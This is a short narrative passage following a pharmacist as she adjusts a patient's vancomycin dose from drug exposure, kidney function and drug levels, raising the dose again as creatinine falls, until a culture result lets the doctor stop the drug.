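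The patient's exposure over 24 hours is the daily dose divided by her clearance. With a half-life of 5 hours, her exposure on 2 g a day would settle at about 410 mg·h/L, inside the German hospital's target of 400 to 600. With a half-life of 10 hours, it would reach about 820. Halving the dose brings it back to 410, so the pharmacist chooses 500 mg every 12 hours. The pharmacist then looks at the fresh run of the dosing software, which gives the same dose, and at the 08:00 recommendation of 1 g.

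She has the authority to change the order, and she records her reasons for the change: creatinine 0.96, level 15 mg/L, ibuprofen stopped. The new recommendation-time creatinine is 0.96, and the usual baseline stays at 0.60. The next re-check is due the following morning, or sooner if creatinine reaches 1.10 or falls to 0.82. The nurse gives 500 mg on time at 20:00.

By the next afternoon the woman's creatinine has fallen to 0.80. This triggers another re-check, because the reduced dose may now be too small. After checking another drug level, the pharmacist raises the dose to 750 mg. A day later the laboratory identifies the bacterium as one that a safer antibiotic kills, and the doctor stops the vancomycin.
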